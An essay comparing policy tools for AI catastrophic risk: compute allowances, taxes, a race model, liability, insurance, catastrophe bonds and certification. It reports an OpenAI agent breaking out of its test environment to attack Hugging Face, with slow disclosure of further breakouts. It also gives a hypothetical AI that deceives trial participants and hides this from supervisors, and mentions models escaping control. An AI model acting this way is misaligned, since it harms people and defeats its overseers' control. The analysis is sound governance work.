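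In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a former government adviser on chip export controls, argues that the powers needed to enforce strict controls are themselves dangerous. Whoever controlled the world's compute could use it to make an authoritarian government permanent, which might be worse than the disaster the controls are meant to prevent. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, unlike uranium, which supporters of strict controls often cite as a precedent. In large quantities, uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can control it without monitoring anyone who uses electricity. Thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the excessively risky uses of chips while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one, but does accept some export controls and identity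 checks on customers.

The comparison with medicines suits a chip registry better than it suits workload checks, which examine what people do with a general-purpose machine, or the remote disabling of chips, which has no equivalent in drug regulation. An allowance scheme that only counts chip-hours in large data centres would be closer to ordinary regulation. It would become more intrusive if it had to distinguish between uses, or if better algorithms meant it had to cover small clusters.

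### Whether separate baskets need more monitoring

Separate baskets for research and serving users need more monitoring than a single cap on compute, because inspectors must classify each chip-hour as well as count it. If a research allowance costs 10 and a serving allowance costs 4, a developer saves 6 by passing off an hour of research as serving. Hiding the hour altogether would save 10, but relabelling is probably harder to detect because the chips and the electricity bill look normal. If the chance of detecting it is only 5%, the penalty has to be at least 120 to deter it, compared with 50 for a hidden hour with a 20% chance of detection.

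Baskets for biological and cyber risk are even harder to monitor, because nobody can measure those risks directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that countries would ideally approve AI projects on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It uses compute thresholds instead because AI safety is not yet understood well enough.

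But a single allowance for assessed risk needs the same estimates, so splitting it into baskets adds little to the inspectors' work. Developers also have a reason to mislabel risks under a single allowance. If biological risk has a weight of 3 and cyber risk a weight of 1, a developer that reports a unit of biological risk as cyber risk saves two allowances. If inspectors are weak, Montero's result on enforcement gives the regulator a further reason to keep the baskets separate.

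## Taxes and combinations of taxes with caps

A tax on compute needs most of the same meters and inspectors as an allowance scheme, but no market. The government sets a charge per unit, and each developer decides how much to use. If developers A and B in the first example had to pay 45 per unit, they would make the same cuts as under a cap of 140, and the government would collect as much as it would from auctioning the allowances.

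The two schemes lead to different results once conditions change. Suppose AI becomes more profitable, so that every cut costs both developers twice as much. Under the cap, their combined use stays at 140 units and the allowance price doubles to 90. Under the tax, they cut only 30 units, so their combined use rises to 170.

For the tax to match the harm, the government also has to keep raising it as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the harm from each operation rises at the same rate, a tax of 45 has to rise to 135 after one year and 405 after two.

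### Revenue, jobs and risk

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. Most of the American debate in 2026 was about redistribution, along with jobs and electricity bills. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from taxes on data-centre water to taxes on robotaxis. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill to tax tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure and care work as automation spreads.

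The taxes with the best prospects fall on data centres. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data-centre electricity, apparently the first of its kind in the country. In Congress, Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a tax on data centres' gross revenue, at a rate still to be decided, and Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10%, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Wyden will chair the Senate's tax committee from 2027. Congress is more likely to remove existing tax breaks, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). One such proposal would stop AI data centres from immediately deducting the full cost of new equipment, which would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years.

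A tax on revenue can take a much larger share of profit. If a data centre makes $10 of profit on every $100 of revenue, a 3% tax takes $3, or 30% of its profit, and Gallego's 10% would take all of it unless the data centre raised its prices. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that even a low single-digit rate could push total taxes above 100% of profits in some parts of the country.

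These taxes are poorly aimed at catastrophic risk. A tax on data-centre revenue charges the same rate whether a customer is storing holiday photos or training a frontier model. Raising revenue can also conflict with reducing risk, because a tax has to change what people do to reduce risk but raises the most money when they hardly change it. In the example of A and B, a tax of 300 would stop all use and raise nothing.

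### What to tax

The proposals for taxing AI directly differ in what they charge for:

| Tax | Amount owed | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Per operation | t × C | Fewer operations |
| Token tax | τ × price × tokens sold | Fewer or cheaper tokens |
| Training tax by size and data | γ × P × D, less an exempt amount | Smaller models or less data |

The simplest tax on compute is a tax per operation. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. If chips rent for $3 an hour, the run costs about $21 million, and a tax equivalent to $1 per chip-hour adds about $6.9 million. Like allowances, any tax on compute needs a standard chip or operation as its unit.

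*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing tokens at the point of sale, as a percentage of their price. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would also get revenue, and companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their data centres.

Cloud companies would check each developer's token count. If they couldn't verify it from the outside, they would charge for the average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the system. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't yet solved the first two steps, so for now every check would need auditors. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own chips would escape the checks.

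They prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations because a developer that halves the operations needed for an answer would also halve its tax per answer, although the answer replaces just as much human work. They say the token tax would stay the same, but it is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall if competition forced the developer to pass its savings on to customers. A fixed charge per token would avoid this.

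Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which of these taxes make sense for raising revenue. In a slightly simplified version of their model, a household's budget each year is

(1 + τC)c + k′ = (1 − τL)w + k + (1 − τK)(r − δ)k + T

Here c is consumption, w is earnings, k is the household's capital, k′ is the capital it keeps for next year, r − δ is the return on capital after wear and tear, and T is a payment from the government. The three tax rates apply to consumption (τC), labour (τL) and capital income (τK). A token tax on consumers is a form of τC, while a tax on chips or data centres is a form of τK. As AI replaces workers, τL raises less revenue. Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on τC, because taxing capital discourages people from building it. At this stage, they would use τK to supplement τC where consumption taxes are hard to collect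 or easy to evade. τK would become the main tax only later, if AI systems produced most economic value and used a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. In a simple version of that later case, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%.

Both papers propose exempting tokens that businesses buy to make something else. The exemption is sensible for raising revenue but would leave a serious gap in a safety tax, because a developer's own experiments and training runs would be exempt. Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that they leave aside taxes meant to change behaviour, including those meant to reduce existential risk.

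The training tax comes from Sammet and Wale, whose forum proposal *Data taxation* is meant to slow progress towards human-level AI. The tax on training a model with P parameters is the fee for all the data it has now seen minus the fee for the data it had already seen:

Tax = Φ(P, D_after) − Φ(P, D_before), where Φ(P, D) = max(γ × P × D − exemption, 0)

The subtraction stops developers from avoiding tax by training in many small steps. Sammet and Wale set γ so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, their figures for ChatGPT, would owe $1 billion. With the same γ and no exemption, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents.

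The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its data, so this is close to a tax per training operation, but it doesn't cover some training, such as repeated passes over the same data. Sammet and Wale estimate that $1 billion is 200 times the cost of the ChatGPT run. Few developers would pay that, so the tax would in practice act as a ban.

One commenter suggested requiring a permit for the largest training runs instead, since fewer than 20 companies could meaningfully advance AI. The commenter also argued that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds far more risk than those that follow. A tax on absolute size charges them all equally, so the commenter would tax only models above some fraction of the current leading model's size.

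### Whether dearer compute makes a race safer

A tax might reduce the compute that developers spend on safety as well as the compute they spend on better models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, provide the main formal test of whether risk then falls. In their model, each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). The results are

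p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

The first equation gives the performance of the developer's AI. In the second, s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. The crucial number is θ, which determines how much a rise in performance lowers the odds of safety. If θ is 1, a 1% rise lowers them by about 1%, unless the developer spends more on safety.

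A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, each developer loses an amount d. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause a disaster independently, so developer i's expected payoff is

σqᵢ − (1 − σ)dᵢ − r(Xs + Xp)

where qᵢ is its chance of winning and σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster. The developers choose at the same time, each knowing the others' situation.

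Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β.

To see why, suppose two developers each have a 90% chance of safety, α and β are both 0.5, and a tax halves each developer's compute for both purposes. The tax then multiplies the odds of safety by 0.5^(α − θβ).

| θ | Change in each developer's odds of safety | Chance of no disaster (81% before the tax) |
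|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% lower | 78% |
| 1 | None | 81% |
| 1.5 | 19% higher | 84% |

Developers would also change how they divide their compute, which makes the effects smaller but doesn't reverse them. So a tax helps if the added difficulty of making more capable systems safe outweighs the improvement in safety research from extra compute, and it does harm if the reverse is true. An allowance price raises r just as a tax does, so the condition applies to both.

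No one knows which side of that line AI is on. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ, and they checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, not by proof. The model also leaves out some of the main reasons for a tax. Developers can't quit the race, although each exit would remove a possible source of disaster. The model doesn't include time, so delay can't give governments or outside researchers a chance to prepare.

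Charging developers different prices can make the race safer or more dangerous. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the race almost perfectly safe, because the others can no longer compete and the leader can concentrate on safety. But a modest subsidy can reduce safety by bringing the developers closer together or by pushing those behind to cut corners. Even subsidizing the more cautious developer can reduce safety if its rival is only a little less cautious. A tax that exempted one company would give it the same kind of advantage as a subsidy.

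Jensen concludes in a later summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that changing prices alone doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such a discount resembles Christoph's multiplier and depends just as much on the auditors.

### A tax below a cap

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026) proposes combining a tax with two caps. He isn't sure that governments should slow AI down, but wants them to have a good method ready. He thinks extra time is most valuable during a "critical window", when AI is close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study it but hasn't yet reached it. A six-month pause before that window would gain little, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and developers would catch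 up quickly afterwards. He therefore wants limits that last through the window and that governments can tighten or loosen.

His plan for research compute has three layers:

- A hard cap on each company's total research compute in a year. This is for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as a model that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, or AI research that starts to speed itself up.
- A progressive tax on research compute below the cap, for harms that grow more smoothly and that society needs time to adapt to. Small users would pay nothing.
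- A cap on the operations in any single training run. It keeps a company from putting its whole research budget into one enormous model, and it is a backstop against cheating, because a huge run is harder to disguise than thousands of experiments.

Calero targets research compute because most algorithmic progress comes from it. Final training runs use only about 10% of research compute, though that figure comes mainly from one company in one year. A company could raise its research cap by submitting a safety case that regulators approve, so safety work would directly increase the compute it could use.

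He gives no tax rates, but an example shows how the layers fit together. Suppose a company's next unit of research compute is worth 100 − x to it after paying for the chips, where x is the number of units it already uses. The first 40 units are tax-free. After that, the tax on each unit is x − 40, and the cap is 100. The table compares this with a flat tax and a plain cap that both start at the same level of use.

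| Value of each unit | Flat tax of 30 | Cap of 70 | Progressive tax, cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Higher by 40 | 110 | 70 | 90 |
| Higher by 80 | 150 | 70 | 100 |

Under the combined scheme, the company can expand as compute becomes more valuable, but it pays more for each increase and eventually has to stop. Calero sees the early flexibility as an advantage because it relieves some of the pressure that builds up under a fixed limit. He admits that the tax also restrains expansion less over time.

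The progressive tax loses the main benefit of trading. A company that uses 90 units pays 50 for the last one, while a company that uses 60 pays 20, so moving a unit of research from the smaller company to the larger one would create value. The tax is designed to discourage this. Calero rejects cap-and-trade mainly because he thinks an operation in frontier research does more harm than one in a start-up. If he is right, the higher rate for large companies is an advantage.

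It also gives companies a reason to split up. In the example, a company that uses 90 units pays 1,250 in tax, while two companies that use 45 each pay a total of 25. Tax authorities would have to treat related companies as one, as Calero recognises, and decide what counts as research. He would count any compute that a company controls and whose results help its research. He would check the total by subtracting the compute used for customers from all the compute the company owns, but a company could still pass research off as work for customers.

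Another weakness is that the caps restrain only the leading companies. Those behind could catch up, partly by using published research, which might make the race closer. Calero suggests a cap on the whole field might also be necessary. That cap would have to be divided among companies, which again raises the choice between fixed shares and tradable allowances.

For job losses, he proposes a separate tax on AI services that rises with the capability of the model. The rising rate is based on the assumption that more powerful systems tend to replace workers while weaker ones help them. If the evidence shows that job losses depend on how much AI people use rather than how capable it is, he would switch to a flat tax, and if AI isn't replacing workers, he would have no tax. If either tax were too high, companies would switch to running freely downloadable models themselves.

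### Objections to taxing compute

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, starts from the standard economic result that governments should tax what people consume instead of what businesses use to produce it. Drug companies, weather forecasters and banks all use compute, so a tax on it would make their products more expensive too. Data centres are also capital, and he argues that when investors can easily put their money elsewhere, a tax on capital lowers workers' wages.

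This argument is strong against taxing compute for revenue but much weaker against a tax that corrects a harm. Korinek and Lockwood share his doubts about taxing compute for revenue, but they include taxes on harmful side effects among the standard recommendations for a good tax system. Calero answers that a tax meant to slow AI down is supposed to distort the market.

Albrecht considers harmful side effects but doubts that compute's side effects are harmful on balance. Companies learn from one another's work, and a technology as widely useful as AI may produce inventions that its makers never profit from. These benefits might justify a subsidy instead of a tax, though he is sceptical of that too. This is a factual dispute, and he may be right about compute in general. But someone could accept his case for cheap weather forecasts and still want a tax on the largest training runs.

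He also expects compute to be hard to define for tax purposes. Companies could avoid a narrowly defined tax by relabelling their work, but a broad definition would tax every laptop. Exempting small users would solve the laptop problem but not the relabelling, which is also a problem for allowances. Allowances could also lead companies to move abroad, as he worries a tax would.

Another objection is that a tax works too slowly. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz responds to a proposal to discourage people from letting AI run unsupervised by charging a small tax each time a program calls a language model. He points out that tax authorities usually collect after the event, so if an AI system escapes control or suddenly becomes much more capable, the damage may be done before anyone notices that the tax is unpaid. A system running on stolen computers also won't pay the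 tax.

He adds that a fixed tax per call would push developers towards bigger models. Suppose a small model needs ten calls at 1 cent each to finish a task, while a large one needs a single call at 15 cents. Without the tax, the small model is cheaper, at 10 cents. With a tax of 1 cent per call, the small model costs 20 cents and the large one 16.

Mowshowitz would rather tax training runs, at a rate that rises faster than their size. Large runs are easier to find, and a government could demand payment before the run starts. Requiring payment in advance would partly address his own objection about timing, but a developer that can afford the tax could still go ahead with a dangerous run. Calero's hard caps are meant for this case.

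### What each can do that the other can't

A tax works even with only two or three developers, because they don't need anyone to trade with. Because there are no allowances, no developer can corner the market, buy them up to keep a rival out, or save them for a later surge, though developers may rush to train before a tax increase. A developer planning a training run knows what it will pay, at least until the rate changes.

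Governments can also administer a tax through their existing tax offices, auditors and courts. Faivre and Cen point out that in the United States, a tax can pass the Senate by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas most other laws need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. The president could still veto it. Part of the tax revenue could pay for the inspectors that either a tax or a cap needs, although auctioning allowances would also raise money.

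Allowances let a government promise that total use won't exceed a certain amount, however profitable AI becomes. This matters most in a race. If a developer expects a $1 billion run to earn it $100 billion, a tax would have to exceed $99 billion to stop the run. If the tax were $10 billion, the government would collect the money, but the developer would still go ahead.

A cap is also easier to use in an agreement between rival countries. Suppose the United States and China both agree to tax compute at $1 an hour. Either could collect the tax from its leading developer and return the money as a research grant or a defence contract, leaving the developer little reason to use less compute. Inspectors would have to trace every subsidy to prove that the tax had been refunded. With a cap, they would only have to count the compute used, regardless of who paid for it.

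## Liability, insurance and bonds

A compute tax is the same for an operation that harms nobody as for one that helps a terrorist. Under liability, a developer pays only if its system does damage. If the developer expects a 10% chance of paying $100 million, its expected cost is $10 million, and a safeguard that halves the risk is worth buying for up to $5 million. The government doesn't have to estimate the harm in advance, but it also doesn't limit the amount of AI activity.

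Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares AI policy with climate policy. Scientists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to climate damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a tax works better than lawsuits. Weil thinks lawsuits work better for AI, because it's hard to estimate beforehand how much risk a developer's decision adds, but often easier to trace damage to a system afterwards.

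Tort law, which covers most civil claims for injury and loss, often requires victims to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Weil prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm however careful it was. A negligence rule gives developers a reason to adopt well-established safeguards, while strict liability also gives them a reason to invent better ones. Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI and worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. He replies that if AI has benefits its developers can't profit from, governments should subsidise those benefits directly instead of excusing developers from paying for harm.

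### Damage that no firm could pay for

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion faces a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected cost is at most $1 billion. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. A safeguard that halves the chance of disaster is worth $5 billion to society but only $500 million to the firm. Halving the size of the disaster, to $5 trillion, is also worth $5 billion to society, but nothing to the firm, because it would go bankrupt either way.

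Damage on this scale is plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If a disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to sue or to hear the case, so liability would add nothing to the strong personal reasons that the people running the firm already have to avoid it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

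Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court should charge its developer punitive damages for the larger risk.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each receive $100,000 in ordinary damages. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

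A developer would expect to pay the full $2 billion only if the near miss were certain. If such a system has a one-in-ten chance of failing in this small, revealing way, the expected payment is $200 million. To make the developer bear the whole risk, the court would have to award $20 billion, which is $2 billion divided by that chance. The firm's assets then again limit what it can pay. In the trillion-dollar example, liability leaves $9 billion of expected damage unpaid. Punitive damages can cover it only if the chance of a near miss is at least 0.9%, because below that the award would exceed the firm's assets.

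Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if warning shots are unlikely, or if the measures that prevent small harms do little to prevent large ones. He doubts either is true. The events of 2026 support him on the first point, at least for cyberattacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes how an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, after which OpenAI and other developers disclosed further breakouts. But they often took weeks or months to do so, and in some cases waited until independent researchers had found out. Disclosure matters for Weil's approach because courts can't impose liability for near misses that nobody reports.

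In this scheme, a jury would set the price after hearing experts from both sides. Weil argues that a jury has better evidence than a regulator, because by then the system has failed, and the way it failed is evidence of how dangerous it was. The jury would still have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. In his example, the award differs by $1.8 billion depending on whether the jury accepts one expert's estimate of 0.2% or another's of 0.02%.

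American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages, such as the multiple of 200 in the clinical trial. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but would prefer that legislatures do it, because developers will take precautions only if they know the rules in advance.

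Unlike ordinary liability, the scheme can charge for the risk of human extinction, provided a smaller failure comes first. But it can't cover harms with no clear legal cause. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that does damage. Meta contributed to the damage, but no court would make it pay.

### Making rivals pay

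Friedman proposes that other developers pay whatever the responsible firm can't. He bases this on US state guaranty funds, through which insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails.

Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each, and one of them creates the risk in the earlier example. Together they could pay $5 trillion, so the industry's expected cost rises from $1 billion to $5 billion. If the disaster also halved the value of the other four, the expected cost would be $3 billion. The firm that creates the risk still expects to lose only $1 billion, so its own incentive hasn't changed. But its rivals now face up to $4 billion in expected losses, which gives them a reason to make it reduce the risk.

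They could do this by agreeing on safety practices and audits, or by sharing tools that detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems. At present a developer has little reason to build such tools for others, because they are easy to copy and hard to profit from. Each rival would still prefer that the others pay for the monitoring. Competitors can also use such agreements against customers or start-ups, so the antitrust exemption that Friedman suggests is a drawback of the scheme.

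A court would determine the total damage, and a formula would divide the unpaid part among the rivals according to how risky each one is. Friedman suggests basing the formula on compute, the number of parameters and revenue from AI, much as American bank regulators use a formula to charge banks for deposit insurance. The formula would understate the risk of a small but dangerous model, for the same reasons that compute is an imperfect measure of risk.

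The obvious objection is that a developer may take more risks if others will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible firm has nothing left. But he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy the firm's technology. The law could instead charge the rivals before the firm goes bankrupt and treat their money as a loan that the firm must repay. He also points out that developers can already leave part of the bill to the victims, who are much less able than rival developers to prevent the damage.

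None of this helps if nobody survives, because the rivals' liability begins only when a court finds the first firm liable.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy its system only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it a policy, or investors to put up enough money to do without one. This would involve somebody more cautious than the developer, and the developer would start paying as soon as it deployed the system.

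Suppose the law requires $50 billion of cover, and an insurer estimates a 0.1% chance each year of paying all of it. The expected payout is $50 million a year, and the premium would be higher to compensate the insurer for uncertainty. A firm worth $1 trillion could already lose the full $50 billion, so the requirement changes its incentives little. Without insurance, a start-up worth $1 billion could lose only that amount, but its premium would reflect the full $50 billion. Compulsory insurance therefore corrects the incentives of small developers most, unless the required cover exceeds what the largest ones own.

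Insurance probably can't cover extreme AI risks. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) gives two reasons why insurers don't cover them. Insurers set premiums from a stable record of past losses, which AI doesn't have, and a catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer's capital and strain even reinsurers, which insure the insurers. In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. Cases like these could eventually give insurers the loss record they need to cover smaller harms, but that record would be of little use in pricing the risk of a pandemic.

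A requirement to buy insurance becomes a ban if insurers refuse to sell it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how uncertainty about liability caused an insurance crisis in the United States in the 1980s, when makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, day-care providers and local governments struggled to find affordable cover, or any cover. Weil would accept such a ban on an AI system whose developer can't show that it is safe. But insurers may also refuse to cover a safe system because they have no data.

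The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to insure themselves up to a limit and capping their liability there. Weil opposes such a cap for AI. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so regulators can use strict rules to make up for the incentive the cap removes, but nobody yet knows what rules would make a very capable AI system safe.

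An insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since it would never have to pay the claim. If its policies also covered the punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses, however, premiums would reflect part of that risk.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers proposes raising the money from investors instead, as insurers already do for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors buy a bond, and a separate legal entity keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage.

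The coupon would have a base rate set by investors and a surcharge that depends on the developer's safety practices. An independent body would rate those practices in a Catastrophic Risk Index, drawing on the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

AI Frontiers assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand four to six times that as compensation for a risk nobody understands well. The coupon is then

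2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350–500 million. The market might grow to $3–5 billion within years. These figures are based on what developers might be willing to pay, not on the damage they might do. Even $5 billion is 0.05% of the $10 trillion disaster and 4% of the $125 billion that Friedman cites as the estimated cost of Hurricane Katrina.

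The safety incentive is correspondingly small. Suppose a poor rating raises a developer's coupon from 10% to 14% on $100 million of bonds. The developer pays an extra $4 million a year, while according to AI Frontiers, frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. A government could increase the incentive by requiring more cover, but investors would have to be willing to supply it. They may be less willing than buyers of hurricane bonds, because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares. AI Frontiers suggests that a failure to sell the bonds would be a sign that the danger is greater than people assume, but it could equally mean that investors don't want to add to the losses they would already suffer on their shares.

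The bond contract must define a catastrophe, and each definition has a drawback:

- A court award is accurate, but victims and investors might wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, allows quick payment but may not match the actual harm.
- Total AI losses across the industry avoid arguments over who was responsible, but spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them.

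AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, so that the money goes into escrow when the event occurs and a court later releases it. Either way, the bond market would give no warning of extinction. If nobody survives, investors in AI catastrophe bonds are no worse off than holders of government debt, so they have no reason to demand a higher coupon for that risk. Assessors could still include it in the safety rating.

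### Protection in return for certification

Ball proposes nearly the opposite trade. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and in return certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants this system to replace lawsuits in this area because he thinks lawsuits set standards badly.

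Most tort cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so few set a precedent that other developers can follow. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. About half of the money in tort cases goes to lawyers and administration, whereas the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries is estimated to deliver 85% of its money to victims. Ball accepts tort law for many everyday uses of AI and thinks a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes during testing and starts defrauding people.

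Under his scheme the certifier sets a standard, and nobody puts a price on risk. A developer decides whether meeting the standard costs less than the lawsuits it avoids. If it expects misuse claims to cost $50 million a year, it will spend up to that much on certification. A developer that never expected to lose in court would have no reason to join. The firm's assets also limit how much the protection is worth to it. In the trillion-dollar example, protection from a $10 trillion claim is worth at most $1 billion to the firm.

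Certification comes before any harm, so it doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. But once certified, a developer has less reason to go beyond the standard, and victims of misuse may lose their claim against the only party able to pay. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, with safeguards against their lowering standards to win business. Government oversight doesn't guarantee that such safeguards will work, since the German banks underreported risk using models their supervisors had approved.

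Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a simpler version in Congress in June 2025, which The Independent describes in *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. Her bill would shield developers that publish how their systems work, unless they act recklessly, and leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals liable for mistakes they make with AI. Disclosure costs developers much less than meeting a safety standard, so the public would get less in return for giving up its claims.

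### The White House proposal of November 2026

In November 2026 the Trump administration seemed to move towards protection as well. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, describe a "new rule" that protects AI developers from damages over hacks like the attack on Hugging Face. News reports of the same meeting, held on 12 November by Trump's AI task force, don't support the word "rule". They describe a recommendation to government agencies, and they disagree about who would benefit:

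- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, reports that the task force urged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI attacks overwhelm. These companies are the victims.
- CNA cites an official statement that the task force discussed ways for banks, energy companies and other critical industries to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. They too are mostly potential victims.
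- Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, quotes an unnamed official who said that agencies should limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension. Its account presents this as a way to get AI companies to report incidents.

The full text of the recommendation doesn't appear to be public, so it's unclear who would benefit. But a request to agencies about enforcement wouldn't by itself stop private lawsuits, which mostly fall under state law.

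Protecting developers would also contradict what the task force had said a month earlier. Its head, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that one of his deputies, Scott Kupor, pointed to existing product-liability law as a way to hold developers to account.

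Protecting companies that report attacks makes sense because courts, insurers and regulators all need the information. A 2015 law protects businesses that share data about cyberattacks, but only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes banks and utilities asking for an extension to 2035. Protecting a developer when it reports damage is a much smaller concession than protecting it from having to pay for that damage.

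### Comparison with allowances

| Instrument | Who estimates the risk | What limits the total | When the charge changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers beforehand, courts afterwards | Nothing | When courts or legislatures change the rules |
| Shared liability | Developers and their rivals | Nothing | As above, or when the formula's inputs change |
| Insurance | Insurers | Nothing, unless insurers refuse cover | Usually when the policy comes up for renewal |
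| Catastrophe bonds | Investors and safety assessors | Nothing | When the rating changes or the developer issues new bonds |
| Compute allowances | The regulator, when it sets the cap | A cap on compute | With every trade |
| Risk allowances | Evaluators | A cap on assessed risk | With every trade or new assessment |

The price of a compute allowance changes fastest, but it follows the demand for compute rather than the danger from AI systems. If researchers discovered that a common training method makes AI systems deceptive, insurers would raise their premiums at the next renewal. The allowance price wouldn't rise until the regulator reduced the cap, and it might fall if customers lost interest in the affected systems.

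Liability and insurance also don't limit how many developers take a risk. If a hundred developers each paid a fair premium for an independent 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would still be almost 10% a year. If premiums covered the full harm, the benefits from each developer that remained would at least justify its risk, as under a well-set tax. But premiums can't cover the full harm of the largest disasters, so too many developers will take part.

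These schemes also charge developers at different stages. A developer needs compute allowances before it trains a model, so an allowance scheme can affect a system that doesn't exist yet. Weil's compulsory insurance begins at deployment, so it doesn't cover a model that escapes during testing. Damages come last, and if a lawsuit takes years, better algorithms will let developers do far more with the same compute by the time the court rules.

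## Limits that cannot be traded

Allowances, taxes and liability all let a developer take on more risk if it pays more. A regulator can instead set limits that nobody can buy or sell, much as a slow driver can't sell the unused part of a speed limit. For AI, such limits take four main forms:

| Form | What is certain, if the rule is enforced | What stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Who has extra safety duties | How much compute anyone uses |
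| Licence or safety case | No covered system goes ahead until a reviewer accepts the evidence for it | How developers make systems safe, and how many win approval |
| Ceiling on every training run | The size of the largest legal run | The number of runs and their purpose |
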